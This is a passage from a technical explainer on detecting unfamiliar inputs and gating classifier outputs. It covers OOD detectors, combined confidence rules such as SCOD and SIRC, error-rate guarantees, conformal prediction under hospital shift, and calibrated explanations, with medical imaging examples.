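However, p(x) alone can't show whether an image probably came from somewhere else. That depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) ÷ p(x), and a model of the familiar images doesn't estimate p(x | OOD). Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement that follows a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for unfamiliar ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. Values of 2 and −2 are equally likely under the familiar curve, so even a perfect model of the familiar data would give them the same score. But if the two kinds of input are equally common, a value of 2 is about seven times more likely to come from an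 unfamiliar input, and a value of −2 is about 400 times more likely to come from a familiar one.

The likelihood can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the task. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learned how common each breed is would assign a typical dog a likelihood 100 times lower than a typical cat, although both animals are in the training set.

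In experiments, models that described the training images better were not consistently better detectors. Li and colleagues also tested a diffusion model, which learns to rebuild images from noisy versions. Its training set, ImageNet, has no texture categories. The model still often rebuilt photographs of textures accurately, and its scores failed badly at flagging them. Rebuilding can still help detect other changes. Of the 40 detectors that Anthony and colleagues tested, only a diffusion-based one did no worse on unlike colours in any of their three skin-image tests.

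### The case against detectors built on classifiers

Li and colleagues argue that a detector built on a classifier measures the wrong thing. A feature-based score measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training images, and a logit-based score measures whether the classifier is uncertain which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. More training on the same classes won't necessarily fix this, because a classifier has to learn only what separates those classes.

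One network was trained to recognise planes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and was then tested on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. A different network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

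Li and colleagues ran an oracle test to find out how much useful information the features contain. They trained a linear classifier to use the features to tell familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, then tested it on new photographs. They repeated this for each combination of four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar photographs. An ordinary detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, so they treated the classifier's AUROC as the best that any detector using those features could achieve.

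The oracle still couldn't fully separate the harder sets. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects outside the 1,000 categories. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, because no detector can recover a difference that the features don't contain.

Ordinary detectors also fell well short of the oracle. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar photographs to decide how many of the main directions of variation to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best number for one set of photographs made detection worse on the others, so a developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can't choose it in advance.

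A linear oracle isn't strictly an upper limit, since a more flexible method might separate features that a linear boundary can't. *MOOD* (2026), which tests detectors on predictions of material properties, repeated the comparison with a small neural network. The network's AUROC differed from the linear oracle's by only 0.023 on average, so restricting the oracle to a linear boundary may not matter much.

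Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap across seven datasets. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. Balachandran also shows that a bad result can come from a faulty test. One detector scored 0.326 on scanned documents because the supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, was in the training data. After Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the score rose to 0.911.

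Several common remedies don't solve the problem. Developers can add an "anything else" class, but Li and colleagues found that this works only if its examples resemble the strange inputs that arrive later. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice. They also trained a network to make uncertain predictions on a broad set of images from outside its classes. This improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. Measures of epistemic uncertainty, such as disagreement within an ensemble, shrink as the training set grows, even if strange inputs remain just as common.

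The dog example is extreme because a network can distinguish just three classes without learning varied features. Larger networks trained on more diverse images do better. But many medical models also assign one of only a few labels, so the example is more relevant to them than its simplicity suggests.

### Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

One reply to Li and colleagues is that a gate needs to catch only the strange inputs on which the model is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues had already proposed judging detectors by this standard in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), and Jaeger and colleagues also argue for it.

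The reply doesn't help with new classes. A model that knows only planes, cats and trucks is wrong about every dog, so every dog the detector lets through causes a silent failure. The reply is more convincing for covariate shift, where the model may still be right. Guérin and colleagues tested a network that correctly labelled 93.7% of a set of small photographs. After they brightened the photographs, the network still labelled 80.4% correctly, so a perfect detector of brightened images would mostly withhold correct outputs.

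Even a perfect OOD detector misses errors the network makes on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector using the true labels and tested it with two networks on 27 mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images all came from new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

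These shares depend on how many strange inputs are in the mixture. Among the 1,000 invented X-rays, 45 of the 75 errors came from familiar scanners, so a detector that caught every X-ray from the new scanner would still miss 60% of the errors. This is one reason for a gate to use a confidence score too.

Medical images show the same mismatch between unfamiliar inputs and errors. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested models that outline organs and tumours. The models handled some shifted scans well but failed on some familiar scans of Covid patients and kidney tumours. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, with no shift between training and test data. None of the advanced scores consistently detected errors better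 than the softmax probability, although some were designed to improve OOD detection. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert and Kobelke, 2023) tested confidence scores under a range of shifts in four biomedical tasks, and none reliably prevented silent failures.

### Scanner settings and cancer survival

*CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both how easy a shift was to detect and how much it harmed predictions. It used CT scans from 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer to predict four outcomes: overall survival, and survival without the cancer returning at its original site, nearby or elsewhere in the body.

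For each outcome, they trained four models, each on scans with a restricted range of one scanner setting: pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness or X-ray tube current. They then tested each model on 100 scans within that range and 100 outside it. For example, they trained the slice thickness models on scans with 2 mm slices and tested them on scans with 2 mm and 2.5 mm slices.

The C-index measures accuracy as the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk has the event first. As with AUROC, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The C-index fell in all 16 comparisons, by amounts ranging from 0.001 to 0.299.

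The logit-based detectors were of little use. For overall survival, the average AUROC was 0.50 for maximum softmax probability and 0.41 for energy, so energy tended to rate familiar scans as more unusual than unfamiliar ones. In a survival model, the logits describe how risk develops over time, and a large logit therefore doesn't indicate confidence in a label.

Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a score called HazardDev, based on the hazard h(tᵢ), the probability that the event happens in time interval i if it hasn't happened already. The score compares a patient's hazard with the training average h̄(tᵢ):

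HazardDev = [h(t₁) − h̄(t₁)] + [h(t₂) − h̄(t₂)] + … + [h(tₘ) − h̄(tₘ)]

Its average AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.59 for the four outcomes, the best of the methods tested but still poor. The training average in the formula is the same for every patient, so the score ranks patients by their total predicted hazard. A gate that used it would first withhold predictions for the patients with the highest predicted risk, even if they were scanned with familiar settings.

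Four of the 16 comparisons show how loosely detection and harm were related:

| Outcome and changed setting | C-index, familiar setting | C-index, changed setting | HazardDev AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No return elsewhere in the body, exposure time | 0.891 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| Overall survival, exposure time | 0.725 | 0.686 | 0.624 |
| No return at the original site, tube current | 0.741 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
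| Overall survival, slice thickness | 0.658 | 0.657 | 0.542 |

The change in exposure time was about equally detectable for both outcomes in the table, but accuracy fell more than seven times as much for one as for the other. Across all 16 comparisons, the drop in C-index had a correlation of 0.26 with the AUROC of HazardDev, and a rank correlation of only 0.05.

The individual drops are uncertain because each test set had 100 patients and some outcomes had few events. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test the Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours. Anthony and colleagues did test the Mahalanobis distance in the skin-lesion study, and found only a weak correlation (0.39) between how much each colour of ink reduced accuracy and how well the distance detected it.

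The relationship can be closer in other settings. In *MOOD*, detectors separated shifted materials from familiar ones better when the shift increased the model's error more. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) takes the model's output into account by applying the Mahalanobis distance to an MRI scan together with the outline a model drew on it. Among scans from the same site, this distance ranked failures about as well as disagreement within an ensemble did.

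### Scanner type and fetal ultrasound

The method that best detects unfamiliar images can be worse than another at withholding wrong outputs. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied a model that identifies whether a fetal ultrasound image shows the abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They compared its uncertainty with that of networks trained on the same 8,963 images to identify the scanner, the image format or the mother's weight group instead. They trained 160 networks, with five repetitions for each combination of the four tasks and eight ways to measure uncertainty.

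The tests used images from another site with similar scanners, and images from African clinics with less advanced scanners. The anatomy model's accuracy fell at the other site and fell further on the African images. Networks trained to identify the scanner were the best at detecting both shifts for almost every measure of uncertainty. This makes sense because they had learned to pick up differences in texture and noise.

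Wong and colleagues then used each network's uncertainty to decide which of the anatomy model's outputs to withhold. For this purpose, the scanner networks' uncertainty was generally less useful than the anatomy model's own, judged by the accuracy of the remaining outputs averaged over all levels of coverage. An image from an unfamiliar scanner can still clearly show a thigh bone.

The results differed for images of other body parts, which the anatomy model couldn't label correctly. The model's own uncertainty was by far the best detector on one set of these images. On the other set, the scanner networks were slightly better, possibly because some images came from different ultrasound probes.

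Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a score according to its purpose. A hospital that wants to know when its incoming scans have changed, so that it can consider retraining the model, should use the score that best detects unfamiliar images. If the hospital is using a score to decide which cases to send to a clinician, they recommend judging it by the errors that remain among the outputs shown and by how much work the withheld cases create.

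## Combining the signals and setting the threshold

A gate that uses a confidence score and an OOD score needs a rule for combining them into one decision and a threshold that determines how many outputs to withhold. In theory, the best rule is a weighted sum of two quantities. Developers have to estimate one of these or make assumptions about it, because it depends on unfamiliar inputs they usually haven't seen.

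### Two gates in series

The usual method runs the gates in sequence, as in the worked example with 1,000 X-rays, but puts the OOD detector first. The detector's threshold is often set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, describe three faults in letting the OOD detector decide alone:

- The two scores can't compensate for each other. The detector may withhold an input that is unusual but easy to classify, or pass a strange one that the classifier is also unsure about.
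- The decision is all or nothing. The system treats an input just over the threshold as certainly unfamiliar and one just under it as certainly familiar, so its probabilities are miscalibrated.
- Nothing corrects a badly scaled OOD score, such as one that rises too slowly as inputs become stranger.

Their alternative treats "unfamiliar" as an extra label. They relabel the 5% of familiar validation images with the highest OOD scores as "unfamiliar" and fit a curve that converts the OOD score into a logit for that label. The softmax then covers the original labels and the new one, and the system withholds its output when "unfamiliar" has the highest probability.

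The gains were modest. With a nearest-neighbour score, the new method let through 68.2% of the photographs in NINCO, which show objects that resemble ImageNet's categories but don't belong to them, compared with 73.3% for the series recipe. The choice of OOD score mattered more in this test than the way of combining it with the classifier. With the Mahalanobis distance, the series recipe let through only 30.8% of the NINCO photographs, but it withheld or mislabelled 34.1% of the familiar test photographs, up from 27.4% with nearest neighbours.

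### The best rule

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, worked out what an ideal gate would do. The title stands for selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. The user chooses two numbers: t, the share of familiar cases that the gate must accept, and α, the weight on letting unfamiliar inputs through. The gate should then make this total as small as possible:

(1 − α) × error rate among accepted familiar cases + α × share of unfamiliar inputs accepted

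Franc and colleagues prove that the best gate computes the following score and withholds the output if it exceeds a threshold:

s(x) = r(x) + [α·t ÷ (1 − α)] · g(x)

Here r(x) is the expected error, usually 1 minus the true probability of the predicted label. The ratio g(x) is the density of inputs like x among unfamiliar cases divided by their density among familiar ones. If g(x) is 2, inputs like x make up twice as large a share of the unfamiliar cases as of the familiar ones.

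The formula is a sum because accepting an input adds to both parts of the total. It adds (1 − α)·r ÷ t to the first part, divided by t because the error rate is an average over accepted cases only, and α·g to the second. Multiplying both terms by t ÷ (1 − α) gives the score.

With α at 0.5 and t at 0.9, g has a weight of 0.9. Suppose that a threshold of 0.5 lets through the required 90% of familiar cases:

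| Input | r | g | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.14 | Show |
| Clear but unfamiliar | 0.05 | 2 | 1.85 | Withhold |
| Ambiguous but familiar | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.54 | Withhold |

With sensible limits, two gates in series would make the same decisions as the best rule on these three inputs, but they make mistakes on inputs near the limits. Suppose one gate allows r up to 0.3 and the OOD gate allows g up to 0.5. An input with r = 0.29 and g = 0.45 passes both, although its score is 0.70. An input with r = 0.02 and g = 0.52 fails the OOD gate, although its score is only 0.49. The best rule would withhold the output for the first input and release it for the second.

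If α is 0, the score is just r and the gate follows Chow's rule. As α approaches 1, the expected error stops mattering and the gate becomes a pure OOD detector.

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) also derive a weighted sum of this kind from a limit on the share of cases people can review. They show why a threshold on confidence alone is not enough, even if the classifier's probabilities are perfect for the labels it knows. Suppose a model knows only "pneumonia" and "normal". One X-ray has a 90% chance of showing a disease the model has never seen, a 9% chance of pneumonia and a 1% chance of being normal. Another has a 90% chance of pneumonia and a 10% chance of being normal. The model divides its probability between the two labels it knows, so it gives pneumonia 90% in both cases.

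### An earlier shortcut

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, had already pointed out that a gate should withhold both errors on familiar inputs and predictions on unfamiliar ones, so it needs to separate both from correct predictions, not from each other. An OOD detector separates unfamiliar inputs from all familiar ones, so it can improve by giving errors on familiar inputs scores closer to those of correct predictions. In their test on ImageNet photographs, for example, the energy score detected unfamiliar images better than the maximum softmax probability did, but it was no better at separating those images from correct predictions, and worse at separating errors on familiar images from correct predictions.

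Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), starts with a confidence score and lowers it for inputs that look unfamiliar. With the maximum softmax probability p as the confidence score, it withholds outputs for which this quantity is high:

(1 − p) × [1 + exp(−b·(S₂ − a))]

S₂ is a score that tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, such as the total size of the network's features. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar inputs, and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation. For a prediction with 95% confidence, the result depends on S₂ as follows:

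| S₂ | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average for familiar inputs | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 standard deviations below | 2 | 0.10 |
| 5 standard deviations below | 8.4 | 0.42 |

A familiar input therefore keeps almost exactly the rank its confidence gave it, so the gate still catches familiar errors about as well as before. The drawback is that SIRC multiplies where the best rule adds. If the classifier is 99.9% confident about a strange input, multiplying the remaining 0.001 by even 8.4 gives only 0.008, and the output will probably pass. Under the best rule, the gate withholds an output if g is large enough, however confident the classifier is.

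### Learning the rule from deployment data

To use the best rule, developers need r and g. They can estimate r from the classifier's probabilities, but calibration errors in those probabilities carry over to the estimate. The ratio g is harder to estimate because it depends on where the unfamiliar inputs fall. Franc and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data, no method can reliably learn the best gate from any amount of familiar data alone, except in the trivial case where there is only one possible gate.

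The earlier bell-curve example, with familiar values centred on 0, shows why. If one hospital's unfamiliar inputs cluster around 2 and another's around −2, the first needs a gate that withholds outputs for high values and the second needs one that withholds them for low values. Any method that uses only the familiar data will build the same gate for both hospitals, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

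The proof rules out only a method that is guaranteed to work for every kind of unfamiliar input. Detectors such as the Mahalanobis distance rely on unfamiliar inputs lying far from the training data, and can still work when they do.

Franc and colleagues get round the problem with unlabelled deployment data. A hospital could record the images that its model receives, without diagnosing them or sorting the familiar from the unfamiliar. Their method, POSCOD, then has four steps:

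1. Train the classifier on labelled data as usual, and estimate r as 1 minus its highest probability.
2. Mix the training images with the recorded ones and train a source model to tell which set each image came from.
3. Convert the source model's output into an estimate of g. This also requires the share of recorded images that are unfamiliar, which the method estimates during training.
4. Add r and g with the weights from the formula, and set the threshold on familiar data so that the required share passes.

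The source model works because the recorded set contains familiar and unfamiliar images, whereas the training set contains only familiar ones. Suppose the two sets are the same size and 10% of the recorded images are unfamiliar. A type of image that occurs only among familiar cases is then slightly less common in the recorded set than in the training set, so an ideal source model gives it a 47.4% chance of being a recorded image, which corresponds to a g of 0. At 50%, g is 1, and at 52.4% it is 2. An error of a few percentage points in the source model can therefore change the gate's decision. When half the recorded images are unfamiliar, g rises from 0 to 2 over a much wider range, from 33% to 60%.

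In the main experiments, half the recorded images were unfamiliar. The familiar ones came from ImageNet, and Franc and colleagues averaged the total that the gate should minimise over all acceptance rates. These are the results for four sets of unfamiliar photographs, with α at 0.5 (lower is better):

| Method | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability alone | 17.5% | 13.6% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
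| SIRC with an existing OOD score (GradNorm) | 17.0% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| Weighted sum with an existing OOD score (ReAct) | 17.9% | 13.4% | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| SIRC with POSCOD's estimate of g | 14.3% | 12.7% | 8.0% | 10.5% |
| Weighted sum with POSCOD's estimate of g | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

The weighted sum was far better than the alternatives when it used POSCOD's estimate. When an existing OOD score replaced g, the weighted sum had no consistent advantage over SIRC, because such scores aren't density ratios and the proof doesn't apply to them.

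The test favoured POSCOD in one respect, because the source model learned from photographs in the same collections that supplied the unfamiliar test images, whereas the existing scores were designed to work without such examples. Franc and colleagues report that the advantage held for a wide range of shares of unfamiliar images, but a hospital's recorded scans can't include images from a scanner it hasn't bought yet. A related method, from *Know When to Abstain* (2025), compares inputs the model gets right with inputs it gets wrong, so there is no need to decide what counts as unfamiliar.

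Adding a second score can also make error detection worse if that score carries little information about errors. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and combined its maximum softmax probability and entropy with a simple distance between features. Adding the distance lowered the failure-detection AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. Among the 5,000 test photographs that each gate ranked as most reliable, the number of errors rose from 8 to 34. This was a single network, and a better distance might have lowered performance less. All the test photographs resembled the training data, so the distance had no unfamiliar inputs to detect and could only worsen a ranking that was already good.

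### Thresholds based on cost or capacity

Chow's rule requires someone to choose d, the cost of withholding an output. Once unfamiliar inputs are involved, someone also has to choose α.

Reviewers' capacity is easier to measure. If a department handles 200 scans a day and its radiologists have time to read 30 of them themselves, the gate can withhold the model's output for the 15% with the worst scores. Setting this threshold requires recent scans but no diagnoses.

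A fixed review capacity becomes a problem when unfamiliar inputs become more common. Suppose the gate withholds 10% of familiar scans and 80% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the 200 scans are unfamiliar, it withholds about 23 a day, which the radiologists can manage. If a new scanner raises the unfamiliar share to 20%, it withholds 48. To get back to 30, the department would have to loosen the threshold, which would let a larger share of unfamiliar scans through just as they became more common.

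Franc and colleagues avoid this by fixing the acceptance rate for familiar cases only. The best rule then doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which a hospital rarely knows and which may change from month to month. But this puts no limit on the workload, so the department needs a plan for the extra 18 scans.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

A hospital may instead want evidence that no more than, say, 5% of the outputs it shows are wrong. This requires collecting calibration cases with known diagnoses, applying the gate and counting the errors among the accepted cases. The observed error rate alone isn't enough, because a small sample can have few errors by chance.

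Suppose the gate accepts 300 calibration cases and the model gets 6 of them wrong, an error rate of 2%. The 95% upper bound is the true error rate b at which 6 or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time. With m accepted cases and k errors, it is the solution of this equation, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m:

C(m, 0)·b⁰·(1 − b)ᵐ + C(m, 1)·b¹·(1 − b)ᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(m, k)·bᵏ·(1 − b)ᵐ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

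For 6 errors in 300 cases, b is about 3.9%. The hospital can therefore claim an error rate below 4%, but not below 3%.

Certifying a low error rate takes a lot of data. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = 0.05, and certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 299 accepted cases. A single error raises the requirement to 473. A gate that shows 60% of its outputs needs about 500 diagnosed cases to supply 299 accepted ones.

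For the same reason, a stricter threshold can make the guarantee worse. If it leaves only 50 accepted cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 5.8% even when the model gets all of them right. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) saw this effect on images of skin lesions and lymph-node tissue. Beyond a certain point, withholding more outputs lowered the accuracy they could guarantee.

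The bound also assumes that the hospital chose the threshold before seeing the calibration results. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best results, those results may be partly due to chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a false guarantee by the number of thresholds. With nine thresholds, 6 errors in 300 cases give an upper bound of about 5.1% instead of 3.9%.

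In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) keep the correction small by testing few thresholds. Their method sorts the calibration cases by confidence and runs a binary search, moving the threshold up or down depending on whether the bound meets the target. For 5,000 cases, this takes 13 tests. They applied it to a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. With a target error rate of 1%, the gate showed outputs for 78.6% of new photographs, and 0.92% of those outputs were wrong.

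Gogulapati used at most 1,000 calibration photographs and corrected for testing 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. One gate accepted 846 calibration photographs with 15 errors. With the correction, the upper bound on its error rate was 4.0%, compared with about 2.7% for a single threshold chosen in advance. On new photographs its error rate was about 2%, well below the 5% target, so the gate withheld more than it needed to.

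The same experiment shows how a weaker ranking uses up calibration data. These are the shares of test photographs that each gate could show with a guaranteed error rate of 5%:

| Calibration photographs | Entropy | Entropy, softmax probability and distance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | None |
| 500 | 80.6% | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 80.6% |

With 250 photographs, no threshold on the combined score met the target, so the gate had to withhold every output. A hospital with few diagnosed cases may therefore do better by using one good score than by combining several.

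The calibration cases must also be independent. *PathoSafe* tested guarantees for a system that examines microscope images of cells, where many cells come from the same slide. A guarantee that treated every cell as a separate case held in only 20% of repeated splits of the data. Three hundred cells from ten slides provide much less evidence than one cell from each of 300 slides, because a badly stained slide can affect all its cells. Hospitals face the same problem when they have several scans of each patient.

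Calibration cases should also be separate from the data used to build the gate. When Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz used the Mahalanobis distance, the gate withheld or mislabelled 24.9% of the photographs used to set its threshold, but 34.1% of new photographs from the same collection.

Most of these methods guarantee only the error rate among shown outputs. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that earlier work generally doesn't also guarantee how many outputs the gate will show or how useful they will be.

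### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides a different guarantee. It gives each case a set of labels instead of one, and the sets contain the right label at least, say, 90% of the time. (Researchers call this percentage coverage, but it isn't the share of outputs shown.) A simple version with 99 calibration cases works like this:

1. For each calibration case, subtract the probability of the right label from 1.
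2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new case, include every label whose probability is at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%.

The X-ray with probabilities of 66% for "normal", 24% for "pneumonia" and 10% for "tuberculosis" would get the set "normal or pneumonia".

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint probabilities. The new case's result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted results. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the right label. The guarantee holds for any classifier, even one with badly calibrated probabilities, although a poor classifier will need large sets.

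Some developers use conformal prediction as a gate by showing an output only when the prediction set contains one label. Mehrtens and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the outputs shown. Suppose there are two labels and the target is for 90% of sets to contain the correct one. A system could meet this target with 80% correct single labels, 10% wrong single labels and 10% sets that contain both labels. It could also meet it with 10% wrong single labels and 90% sets that contain both, and then every output shown would be wrong. Single labels are usually more accurate than that in practice, but only because the classifier's confidence is informative. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend bounding the error rate directly instead.

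The 90% is also an average over all patients. In their skin-lesion test, the sets for ordinary moles contained the right label more often than the guaranteed rate, and the sets for melanoma contained it less often.

Newer methods use conformal techniques to control the error rate among shown outputs directly. StratCP, described in Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, selects predictions that clinicians can act on while keeping the expected share of wrong ones within a limit such as 5%. A stricter threshold doesn't always lower the error rate. If a gate shows ten outputs and one is wrong, withholding a correct one raises the error rate from 10% to 11%. Many conformal methods assume this can't happen, so *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a guarantee from how little the chosen threshold changes when one calibration case is removed.

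### Guarantees at a new hospital

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. If a new scanner makes the classifier less accurate, the new results no longer fall evenly among the calibration results, and the bound on the error rate fails too.

Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on tissue images from three medical centres and tested it at two others. The conformal sets fell short of their guarantee at the new centres, and also on images from the original centres when the researchers changed the proportion that showed a tumour. A hospital could therefore lose the guarantee by treating more patients with cancer, even if its equipment stayed the same.

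The guarantee gives no sign when it stops holding. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) found this problem in software that traces blood vessels in retinal photographs from three databases, each made with a different camera. Combining results across hospitals can also hide the failure. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that coverage below the target at one hospital can cancel out coverage above it at another. If the sets contain the right label for 85% of patients at one hospital and 95% at an equally large one, the combined figure is 90%, which meets a 90% target even though the first hospital falls short.

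Weighting the calibration cases can sometimes restore the guarantee. Suppose 80% of the calibration patients are under 60, but 50% of the new hospital's patients are. Each younger patient gets a weight of 50 ÷ 80 = 0.625 and each older one a weight of 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5, so an older patient counts four times as much towards the threshold as a younger one. In general, a case's weight is the density of its input at the new hospital divided by the density of that input in the calibration data. Estimating the weights requires inputs from the new hospital but no diagnoses.

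*Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a method that weights the new case as well as the calibration cases. Suppose each of 99 calibration cases has a weight of 1 and the new case has a weight of 20, because such patients are rare in the calibration data. The calibration cases then hold only 99 ÷ 119 = 83% of the total weight. This is too little to support a 90% guarantee, so the prediction set includes every label, which is a reason for a gate to withhold the output.

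*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out two conditions for weighting to work. The probability of each diagnosis given the same input must be the same at both sites, and every kind of input at the new hospital must have been possible in the calibration data. A new scanner can break the second condition, because weighting can't make up for kinds of images missing from the calibration data. If disease rates change instead, Mehrtens and colleagues suggest matching the mix of diagnoses in the calibration set to the new hospital's, if the hospital knows that mix from past records.

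Weighting made no difference in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, which sorted pancreatic tumours into two subtypes. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right subtype for 95% of patients, but on patients from another study they did so for 84.7%, with or without weights. None of the four conformal methods tested did better than 85.3%.

Local calibration gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) first uses a gate to defer some inputs, then calibrates the rest using images with similar features. If an image has few close matches, the method tends to produce a larger prediction set.

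The most dependable remedy is to recalibrate with diagnosed cases from the new hospital. For the tumour detector, 1,000 images from the new centres were enough to restore the guarantee. But recalibration doesn't make the classifier more accurate, so the guarantee may return only because the sets become larger. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* tested several networks on retinal scans from other sites. At one site, one network's sets contained the right label only 75.4% of the time, and 94.8% of the sets had a single label. After recalibration with 10% of the site's own labelled scans, the sets contained the right label 95.4% of the time, but only 20.7% had a single label. A gate that showed only single labels would have withheld about 5% of the network's outputs before recalibration and 79% afterwards.

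## Explanations that carry their own uncertainty

When a gate withholds an output because a score is too low, the doctor who takes over the case doesn't learn which of the patient's details lowered the score. An output that the gate shows may come with an explanation, but most explanation methods don't indicate how reliable the explanation is. Some methods produce a prediction, an explanation and a measure of uncertainty together, and a few explain the uncertainty itself.

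### Venn-Abers intervals

Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*, describe a method for tabular data, such as a list of a patient's test results. It starts by turning the model's probability into an interval, using Venn-Abers calibration and a set of labelled cases kept out of training. For a model that predicts whether a patient is ill, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the calibration cases and the new case to get a score for each.
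2. Temporarily label the new patient "healthy" and fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. The fitting method, isotonic regression, groups cases with neighbouring scores so that the share of ill patients never falls as the score rises.
3. Read the new patient's probability, p₀, from the curve.
4. Change the temporary label to "ill", fit the curve again and read the new probability, p₁.

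The interval runs from p₀ to p₁. The patient must be either healthy or ill, so one of the two curves used the right label. If the user needs a single probability, the method combines the two:

p = p₁ ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₁)

Suppose a diabetes model gives a new patient a score that falls in a group with three calibration patients, two of whom have diabetes. The group's diabetes rate becomes two out of four if the new patient is added as healthy and three out of four if they are added as diabetic, so the interval is 50% to 75%. The combined probability is 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 60%. If the group had 30 calibration patients, 20 of them with diabetes, the interval would narrow to about 65% to 68%.

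A wide interval therefore means that few calibration patients had similar scores, which is a form of epistemic uncertainty. But the score is the only thing about the patient that affects the interval. If an unusual input gets a score that is common among the calibration patients, its interval will be narrow, so this method can't replace an out-of-distribution detector.

### From intervals to feature weights

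To explain the prediction, Calibrated Explanations changes one feature at a time, where a feature is a single item of input such as age, and repeats the calibration. The feature's weight is the resulting change in probability:

weight = p − average calibrated probability after changing the feature

If the feature is a category, the method tries every other category. If it is a number, such as blood glucose, the method finds a nearby threshold and tries the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the values among calibration patients on the other side of it.

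Suppose the patient with a 60% probability has a glucose level of 160 and a family history of diabetes. The nearest glucose threshold is 120, and the three percentiles below it are 90, 100 and 112:

| Change | Calibrated probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50–75% |
| Glucose from 160 to 90 | 20% | 11–22% |
| Glucose from 160 to 100 | 30% | 22–33% |
| Glucose from 160 to 112 | 40% | 33–44% |
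| Family history from "yes" to "no" | 57% | 50–67% |

The three glucose changes give an average probability of 30%, so high glucose has a weight of 30 percentage points towards diabetes. Their intervals run from 22% to 33% on average, and subtracting these two values from 60% gives the weight an interval from 27 to 38 points. Family history has a weight of only 3 points, with an interval from −7 to 10, so it's unclear whether it raises or lowers the predicted probability.

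These intervals leave out some of the uncertainty because the formula subtracts from the single value of 60%, even though the patient's own interval was 25 points wide.

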